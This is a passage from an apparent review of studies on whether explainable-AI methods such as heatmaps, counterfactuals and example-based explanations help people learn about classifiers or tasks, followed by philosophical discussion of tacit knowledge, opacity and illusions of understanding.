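| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% † | 58.7% |
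| SmoothGrad | 74.0% † | 85.0% † | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% † | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% † | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both huskies and leaves. Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies but had the lowest score for foxes, where no method helped. A method that helps people learn about one network may therefore fail with another.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is thin, because users shown the uninformative maps scored slightly lower in two experiments and slightly higher in the third.

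The people who did well with huskies had learned a shortcut. Since the network was wrong about half the pictures, someone who copied it perfectly would have named the right animal only half the time. The volunteers who learned to guess an algorithm's scores for mug shots were in a similar position.

### Why heatmaps did not help with the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons. One was that the fox maps were less faithful, but they did no worse on the deletion test. In the other two experiments, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. Another possible reason was that the fox maps were more complicated, but a program could compress them at least as much.

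The third reason fits the results better. The researchers compared the regions that the maps highlighted in each class, using a program that approximates human judgments of similarity. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions looked very similar. A map that marks the ears of both foxes does not show whether to look at the width of the ears or their points.

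This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. Fifteen examples may be too few for users to learn when a network confuses two kinds of fox, and the network's mistakes may not follow a simple rule.

### Choosing examples and answering questions

Choosing better examples might help users even where improving the maps does not. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses the labels a person gives to pictures to estimate which visual concepts that person relies on, then picks the training pictures whose explanations should do most to correct the person's expectations.

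In a test with 100 people, each person saw 20 pictures with explanations and then predicted the network's answers for 15 new pictures. The first 20 were chosen by a new program or by an older one that treats all learners alike. The new program improved accuracy by 11.5% for road signs (p = 0.007) but made no significant difference for birds.

This does not show that fitting examples to each person works. Rong's team chose the pictures for a simulated learner who could tell apart only two of the four classes, and had all participants first study two classes so that they would resemble this learner. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the experiment also can't show whether explanations helped at all.

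Learners may also need someone to answer their questions. The proposal for a language model that teaches in conversation did not include a trial, but Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tried something similar with human experts. They showed 120 people heatmaps from three networks that had given identical answers for five pictures, and asked which network would be most accurate on new ones. Half then chatted with an expert they believed was an AI system. The other half read about the explanations for 15 minutes.

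The conversations improved people's understanding and their choice of network. Reading improved neither, and it made people less willing to accept the explanations. Participants could still see the heatmaps when they chose, so they had learned to use explanations but may not have been able to choose as well without them.

### Learning the task itself

Three experiments tested whether explanations teach people to find the right answer.

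Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, taught 249 novices to recognise cancer in mammograms. After a first test of six images, participants completed ten rounds in which they studied one labelled image with cancer and one without, then classified four unlabelled images. In the training images, 127 participants also saw the area that Grad-CAM marked, while the other 122 saw only the labels. The researchers used only training images that the network had classified correctly and made sure that the marked areas agreed with those marked by medical experts, so the heatmaps were about as good as possible.

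In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session had nine practice photographs and five test photographs. When students made a mistake in practice, some learned only that they were wrong, some also saw a Grad-CAM map, and some saw a counterfactual explanation. The counterfactual explanation highlights one region of the photograph and one region of a photograph of the other species. Replacing the network's features for the first region with those for the second moves its prediction towards the other species.

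*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) asked 127 people whether various drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants knew each drinker's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. The "AI system" was a standard formula for blood alcohol, so learning to predict it was nearly the same as learning the task. Everyone judged 40 practice cases with feedback and then 40 new cases without it. One group received counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group learned only that he was over the limit.

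| Comparison | Average accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: heatmaps or labels only | 80.7% or 78.2% | 0.077 |
| Birds: counterfactual or no explanation | 78.8% or 71.1% | About 0.13 |
| Birds: counterfactual or Grad-CAM | 78.8% or 74.3% | About 0.49 |
| Blood alcohol: counterfactual or no explanation | 63.6% or 59.0% | 0.003 |
| Blood alcohol: counterfactual or causal | 63.6% or 61.4% | 0.245 |
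| Blood alcohol: causal or no explanation | 61.4% or 59.0% | 0.186 |

Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and no explanation in the blood-alcohol study is statistically significant at the 5% level. The published averages and standard deviations suggest a p-value closer to 0.03 than 0.003, which would still be significant.

### What the blood-alcohol scores measure

The three averages for blood alcohol combine the practice cases with the final test, so they don't measure only unaided accuracy. Kenny and colleagues treat them as test scores, citing *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024), the extended version of the study. The 2022 analysis found no sign that the effect of explanations differed between practice and test, so the advantage probably remained after the explanations stopped.

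Counterfactuals may have helped because each one effectively gives the user a second labelled case. Someone who reads that John would have been under the limit with 3 units also learns the result for a drinker like John who had 3 units. Over 40 practice cases, the counterfactual group saw the equivalent of 80 labelled drinkers, compared with the control group's 40. A fairer control group would get a second labelled drinker with each case, without any wording about what would have changed the result.

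The experiment was too small to settle whether causal explanations help. Detecting a difference of 2.4 points with scores this variable would require about 200 people per group, but each group had about 43.

People learned some facts more easily than others, whichever explanation they got. Between practice and test, accuracy improved for questions about gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not for questions about weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. Features that can take hundreds of values, such as the number of vessel branches in a retina, may therefore also be hard to teach.

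### Why the mammogram result is weak

Spitzer and colleagues call their p-value of 0.077 significant. They had predicted that heatmaps would help, and a one-sided test would give about 0.04. But this analysis does not account for how well each group did before the lesson.

Based on the published subgroup results, accuracy rose from about 68.5% in the first test to 84.65% in the last round for the heatmap group, and from about 66.6% to 82.37% for the labels-only group. Both groups improved by about 16 points. The heatmap group was already almost 2 points ahead before it saw any heatmaps, which accounts for most of its final lead.

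The first test had only six images per person, so a starting gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps may have helped people learn faster in the early rounds, as the researchers suggest. But labelled examples alone were enough for most of the improvement, at least for these images, which included no borderline cases.

Heatmaps may also help some people more than others. Among participants who did not describe themselves as visual thinkers, accuracy rose by 19.2 points with heatmaps and 11.9 without. Among self-described visual thinkers, it rose by about 13.8 points with heatmaps and 19.2 without. The contrast is significant only at the 10% level, so another experiment is needed to test it.

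### Larger and smaller effects with birds

Goyal and colleagues say that their bird results need further study. They also tested nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, who scored 72.4% with counterfactual explanations and 61.7% without. This gap is wider than among graduate students, but nine people are too few to show that beginners benefit more.

*SCOUT* (2020) reports a much larger effect with another way of finding the regions. Learners saw only the highlighted parts of ten pairs of birds and then classified 20 photographs. They were right 95% of the time, compared with 77% for people who had seen whole photographs and 60% for people who had seen random regions. Random regions led to worse results than whole photographs, so hiding most of a bird helps only if the visible part is well chosen.

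That experiment used a single pair of species. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende et al., 2022) tested 25 people on 155 pairs and replaced the species names with letters, since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" can reveal the answer. In this test, people scored 77.4% when taught with SCOUT's method, 76.7% with Goyal's, and 80.5% with a new method.

The new method favours regions that show the same part of both birds, such as the two beaks. A learner who sees one bird's head and another bird's legs has little to compare. When the researchers picked pairs of photographs where the new method did this better than the older methods, it scored 82.1%, while the older methods fell to about 63%. But no group saw whole photographs, so this experiment can't show whether any of the methods teaches better than ordinary pictures.

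The first tests in both experiments were also uninformative, because they offered a "don't know" option and everyone chose it. The final test of the 155 pairs did not offer this option, so someone who had learned nothing would still have gone from 0% to about 50% by guessing.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

People may find a network's explanation easy to judge only if they already know the subject. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested this on 96 English speakers, using ordinary handwritten digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script. For each digit, participants saw the network's answer and the three most similar examples from its training data, and rated how correct the answer was.

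| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people accepted | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people spotted | 77% | 43% |

The percentages leave out ratings in the middle of the scale. When the classifier got a Kannada digit wrong, people who had a definite opinion thought it was right more often than not. They had seen a standard version of each digit, but did not know how much handwriting can vary before one digit becomes another.

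Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people spot errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't show this because everyone saw the examples, and people who hadn't seen them might have done better or worse.

Expertise mattered less for learning the retinal features, which were new to both ophthalmologists and novices, and the two groups improved equally. With Kannada digits, someone who could read the script would have had a large advantage.

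### Explanations that make errors look right

Example-based explanations can also change how people see a network's mistakes. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people a network's answers for handwritten digits. Some saw the three training examples closest to each digit, and others saw three unrelated digits. People then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each answer was correct.

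The training examples made wrong answers look more correct. The average rating of wrong answers rose significantly in two experiments, from 1.62 to 1.82 in one and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. Ratings of right answers hardly changed.

The effect is small, and people still recognised the errors as errors. It may also be partly reasonable, because if a network reads a 6 as a 0 and the examples show zeros that look like sixes, the mistake becomes easier to understand. But a learner in an unfamiliar subject would find it harder to tell "I see why the network said this" from "this is right", and might learn the mistake. An experiment with Kannada digits and a group that sees no explanations could test this.

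Researchers also cannot rely on people's own sense of having learned. Warren and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Ford and Keane's participants rated explanations of errors as slightly more helpful for Kannada digits than for ordinary ones, even though they missed most of the Kannada errors. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) warn that explanations can make people feel they understand when they have learned nothing, and propose setting learning objectives in advance and testing people on them.

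### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the participants in some of them. They adapted five published experiments and ran them on 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They aimed to reproduce how people had ranked the explanations, or how much each explanation had helped people relative to the others, rather than people's exact scores.

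A model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 60% with another, and a model scores 20 points too high on the first and 18 too high on the second. Its scores are then 84% and 78%, which is the right order. If it instead scores 26 points too high on the second, its scores are 84% and 86%, and the order is reversed. The order is correct whenever the model's two errors differ by less than the two human scores do. The method is therefore least reliable for small differences, which are also the hardest to detect in people.

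To study knowledge extraction, the researchers adapted the blood-alcohol study. The models had probably learned the real formula in training, so they replaced it with an invented rule that used five unnamed features. Each model received five labelled cases with counterfactual, causal or no explanations, and then answered 300 questions.

For 13 of the 14 models, the order of the three lessons correlated positively with the human order, and for eight it matched exactly. A random order would correlate positively half the time and match exactly a sixth of the time. The exact matches mean little because the rank of causal explanations in the human data is unreliable. The only secure human result is that counterfactuals beat no explanation. With three lessons and no ties, any order that correlates positively with the human order also places counterfactuals above no explanation, so all 13 models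 reproduced this result.

The advantage may have come from having more data, as it may have for the human participants. Each counterfactual was a complete extra case with its own label, so the models given counterfactuals saw ten labelled cases instead of five.

The models also had the training cases and explanations in the same prompt as each new question. This tests whether a model can apply an explanation but not whether it would remember one. The cases were also rows of numbers, so the results can't show whether a person could see a faint ring around an optic disc.

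In the other four experiments, the average correlation with the human order ranged from 0.51, for how willing people are to follow advice after a loan rejection, to 0.76, for how much they want to see a recommended film. Two Claude models had negative correlations in an experiment on improving a medical classifier.

Kenny and colleagues found that 100 answers per model recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings in that model's full results. This shows that each model's answers are consistent, but more answers would not correct a bias that the model has and people do not. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to compare candidate explanations before a human experiment, and do not expect the models to replace the experiment. For example, researchers with ten candidate explanations could use models to choose three, then test those on people alongside a labels-only group.

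### Testing whether the learning lasts

Most of these experiments were short. Colin's participants took 5 to 8 minutes in total, Spitzer's about 14 and Warren's about 28. The final scores measure what people could do minutes after seeing the explanations, which may be quite different from what they could do a month later.

A retention test would bring the same people back after several weeks, without a refresher, and give them new cases. The control groups would have to come back too, because everyone forgets something. In the leaf example, if the explanation group's score fell from 70% to 63% and the labels-only group's score fell from 66% to 56%, the advantage of explanations would have grown from 4 points to 7.

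Such a test could also compare ways of teaching the same feature. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite research in which people learned more by producing explanations than by receiving them. One group could read that male retinas tend to have more branching vessels, while another looked at the same labelled photographs and wrote down the difference themselves. Reading the rule might well give better scores on the first day, but only the later test would show which group had retained it.

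## Whether what users gain counts as knowledge

After a short lesson, ophthalmologists picked the male retina from a pair about two times in three. The same study also produced a published list of five differences between men's and women's eyes. Philosophers, doctors and engineers disagree about whether a skill like this or a set of statements like these amounts to knowledge, partly because some are thinking of a single patient's diagnosis and others of a general law of nature.

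### Scientific hope and medical doubt

Vinuesa and colleagues believe that networks trained on scientific data may already contain new principles, and that explanation methods can translate these into human knowledge. They want the result to be a simple law with a causal mechanism, such as an equation with as few terms as the data allow.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to bring the trust, transparency and fairness that advocates promise for decisions about individual patients. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi's group still accepts using these methods to study how a system behaves in general. The group objects that a user often cannot tell whether the explanation of one particular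 case makes sense, and falls back on intuition.

The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The uses Ghassemi and colleagues allow include comparing thousands of retinal photographs to find a general sign, but not helping a radiologist decide whether to believe one diagnosis.

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations of single cases where the inputs have a clear meaning, as when a doctor judges whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. They accept that heatmaps of scans are harder to judge, and that an explanation reveals causes only if the model is causal. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about mechanisms from an ordinary classifier, so Vinuesa and colleagues want to combine explanation with separate methods for inferring causes.

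*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus in medical opinion and no trend over time. On scientific discovery, one side hoped for new knowledge, while the other feared false explanations of mechanisms.

Researchers could test the doubt about single patients with a trial in which doctors judge cases with or without explanations. The cases would include some of the system's mistakes, and researchers would count how many each group caught. They would need to test the hope for general knowledge separately, by checking whether the extracted features hold in new patients.

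### Is opacity the obstacle?

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

Sullivan's first example is a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had more than 70% of the other kind as neighbours. The board ended up segregated, although a coin could stay put with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind. The model showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they do. Later surveys gave some evidence that such preferences influence where people move, which watching each coin more closely would not have provided.

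Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong and the network can add to their understanding.
- Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it routinely. This suggests that it relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so the link to the diseases themselves is weaker.
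- The last was given pairs of dating-site photographs, one of a gay and one of a straight person, and told them apart with an accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers saw support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Since the three are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why we learn more from the first than from the last.

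Critics reply that a user cannot establish the link without knowing something about the network. Evidence for the link has to concern a particular feature, so a user who doesn't know which features the network relies on doesn't know what to test. Doctors know a great deal about collapsed lungs, but a network that detects them from the chest drains used to treat them explains nothing about lungs. Computer scientists also don't fully understand why large networks do well on new data, when the same networks can memorise random labels. On this view, an opaque network can give users ideas about what to investigate but can't explain why something happens.

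In later work, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details. This brings the two sides closer, because finding those features requires some of the transparency the critics ask for. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that users need more outside evidence and more transparency when a mistake could do more harm. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "understanding". In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart (2025) therefore first defines explanatory understanding for a simple setting, then asks when networks can provide it.

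The critics have the better case while a sign remains unnoticed, because nobody has yet proposed a link to gather evidence about. Once someone has proposed a feature, such as the number of vessel branches, Sullivan is right that the claim depends on measurements in real eyes and gains little from a closer look at the weights. An experiment could test how much opacity hinders researchers in finding such features. Two groups would study equally accurate networks, but only one group would learn which features its network used. If both groups' hypotheses did equally well on new data, opacity would matter little for discovery.

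### Opaque networks as a source of hypotheses

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the evidence for it doesn't have to come from the dream. Duede argues that an opaque network can similarly suggest a claim that scientists then justify by other means.

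One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gradients showed that three measurements mattered most to the predictions. The mathematicians used these to propose a formula, found knots that didn't fit it, and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be valid even if all the network's predictions had been wrong.

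In the other case, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur, with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede argues that the improved theory is supported by physics and by the theory's own predictions, so nobody has to show that the network represents these quantities.

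Opacity still matters when the network's output is the finding, as when a network predicts the shape of a protein. Duede's argument also works best when the inputs already have names, as the knot measurements did. With photographs, someone has to turn a heatmap or an altered image into a hypothesis, and may be guessing.

The retina study fits Duede's account well. Its claim about vessel branches rests on 400 new photographs, so the weakness of its heatmaps doesn't affect the claim. But because the evidence doesn't depend on the heatmaps, it is hard to say that anyone learned the claim from the network. Five of the study's 14 hypotheses passed both tests. If ophthalmologists who had never seen the network's pictures wrote 14 hypotheses and five of those also passed, the network would have contributed nothing. Hypotheses drawn from a network trained on shuffled labels would also work for this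 comparison.

### What chick sexers know

Some people gain a skill without being able to state a rule. Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and the standard example is the sexing of day-old chicks. Professional sexers sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour and look at each for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (The Last Word on Nothing, *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday*).

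Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found a rule that covers much of this skill. They watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in a set of pictures. The area contained a bump the size of a pinhead, which is rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They explained this difference on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested novices on 18 pictures before and after reading it. Other novices took the test twice without the sheet. Neither group was told which answers were right.

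| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

The sheet also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The picture-by-picture correlation between their scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The sheet therefore served as a substitute for the professionals' judgment, including its errors.

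But the novices matched the professionals only on pictures. The pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bump to see its shape better. At work, the professionals reported over 99% accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices could have done the same job straight away. The professionals had also spent years learning rare types that the simple rule doesn't cover.

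Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, so they would say that a chick sexer can know a chick is male without being able to say what they see. Philosophers who require a person to have reasons they can give would disagree. Both sides accept the same accuracy figures, so more accurate sexers would not settle the matter.

Even on the generous view, the chick sexer knows only that this chick is male, not how male chicks differ from female ones. A person would need to know the difference to write an instruction sheet. The grandmasters who found AlphaZero's moves may similarly know that a move is good without knowing what makes it good.

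An unstated skill is also harder to check for shortcuts. Sexers could cut open a doubtful bird and look at its organs, but that only shows whether the answer was right. To find out which features a person uses, researchers can test the person as they would a classifier, by changing only one feature of an image and seeing whether the answer changes. If ophthalmologists switched from "female" to "male" when only the ring around the disc became darker, we would know they had learned to use the ring, whatever they said about it.

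### Rules that are too long to learn

Some of what a network has learned may not fit into any rule that a person could remember. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that deep networks often do understand their subject, in the sense that they contain a model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. But Freeborn calls this understanding fractured, because it doesn't match the symbols that scientists use and does little to unify different cases.

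A rule can quickly become too long, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose many independent signs distinguish men's retinas from women's, each with an effect size of 0.3, about that of the strongest confirmed feature. If each sign follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, someone who combines n of them perfectly will pick the male retina from a pair of one male and one female with probability Φ(0.3√n / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

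| Signs in the rule | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 80 | 97% |

Eighty such signs would be enough to match the best network's AUC of 0.97. A person could learn five of them, but hardly eighty. If one strong sign accounted for most of the accuracy, as in chick sexing, a single sentence would be enough to teach it. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for the retina.

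The usual reply is that a short rule can be true and useful even if it is incomplete. In the example, the first sign remains a real difference between men and women even if nobody finds the other 79. Galileo's rule for falling objects was useful although it left out air resistance. Vinuesa and colleagues add that people master complicated systems, such as nuclear reactors, through a series of easily explained steps.

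The reply fails for some tasks. Suppose ten independent signs are each present in half of all eyes, and an eye is male exactly when an odd number of them are present. A rule that uses all ten signs is always right, but a rule that uses only nine is right half the time, no better than guessing. So a partial rule is useful when each sign adds its own evidence, but may be worthless when what one sign indicates depends on the others.

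Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, calculate what a concept is worth to someone with little data. A farmer can run one trial to learn the effects of two fertilisers. If the farmer knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, one well-designed trial teaches something about both. Let ρ be the correlation between the two effects, and let the trial's random error vary as much as the effects do. The best trial then removes this share of the farmer's uncertainty:

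(1 + ρ)² / (2(2 + ρ))

With ρ = 0.8, the share is 58%. A farmer who knows nothing about nitrogen has to treat the effects as unrelated (ρ = 0) and expects to remove only 25%. The advantage disappears if the fertilisers have nothing in common or the farmer can run unlimited trials. Knowing only some of the relevant concepts helps or, at worst, makes no difference. Davies and Sankar also cite their experiment in Uganda, where farmers who received concepts and data made more profitable decisions than those who received only data.

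A new concept can also shorten a rule that seemed impossibly long. In chick sexing, the shape of one bump replaced most of a list of types. One sexer spoke of 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000.

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a short rule loses by fitting rules with one, two, five or more signs and plotting their accuracy on new photographs. If accuracy levels off near the network's after a few signs, the objection from complexity fails for that task. If accuracy climbs slowly, that would support the objection but wouldn't prove it, because someone might still find a concept that replaces twenty of the signs.

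### Illusions of understanding

Users may also gain less knowledge than they think. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who trust AI tools to overcome their own limits may produce more but understand less. They describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. A doctor who has seen a convincing heatmap might overestimate their understanding of the network, or even of the disease. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the false impression that such explanations leave "ersatz understanding".

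The other illusions that Messeri and Crockett describe affect whole fields. Scientists may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think a tool is objective, although it reflects its developers and its training data. In retinal research, this could mean that everyone studies signs that show up in photographs and that software can trace, while no one examines signs that need a different instrument. Messeri and Crockett doubt that better models alone will remove these risks, but they do not want scientists to give up AI.

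Their article is an argument from research on how people think, and it doesn't measure how often scientists have these illusions. The illusion of depth is the easiest to test. Researchers can ask people to rate how well they understand a network, have them predict its answers or explain a new case, and then ask them to rate their understanding again. If the ratings fall, people had overrated their understanding. In the user studies, people's satisfaction with an explanation was a poor guide to their accuracy. Testing the illusion of breadth would take longer, because researchers would have to measure how the range of questions in a field changed after it adopted AI, and compare that with the change in similar fields that adopted it later.

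### Judging by what remains

In *AI to Learn 2.0*, Shintani (2026) proposes asking what remains after a person finishes working with an AI system. The capability residual is what the person can then explain or do under conditions that a reviewer states in advance, including which aids are allowed. The artifact residual is what the person can keep, such as an equation or a set of instructions, if people can use and check it without the AI.

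For capability, Shintani grades the evidence from 0 to 3:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the finished work |
| 1 | The person's own report, or a rehearsed account |
| 2 | A successful explanation of the central reasoning |
| 3 | Success on a controlled task that requires applying or transferring the skill |

The two residuals distinguish cases that are both called "knowledge". A chick sexer who can't explain a decision has a capability but leaves no artifact, while a published rule about vessel branches is an artifact even if nobody can see the difference by eye. The ophthalmologists' test on new pairs without the network would probably count as level 3 for that task, though Shintani asks for separate evidence that a skill lasts or that the AI caused it.

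Shintani cites studies that show why success with the system is a poor guide to what users retain without it. In one, school students who practised mathematics with a general AI tool did better during practice than students who practised alone, but worse in a later exam without the tool. In another, physics students who used a specially designed AI tutor scored higher than students in an active-learning class on a test straight after the lesson.

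Shintani acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the approach improves learning. A trial could assign some research groups to plan for both residuals from the start and let others use AI as they normally would. Months later, each group would work on a new problem without access to the system.
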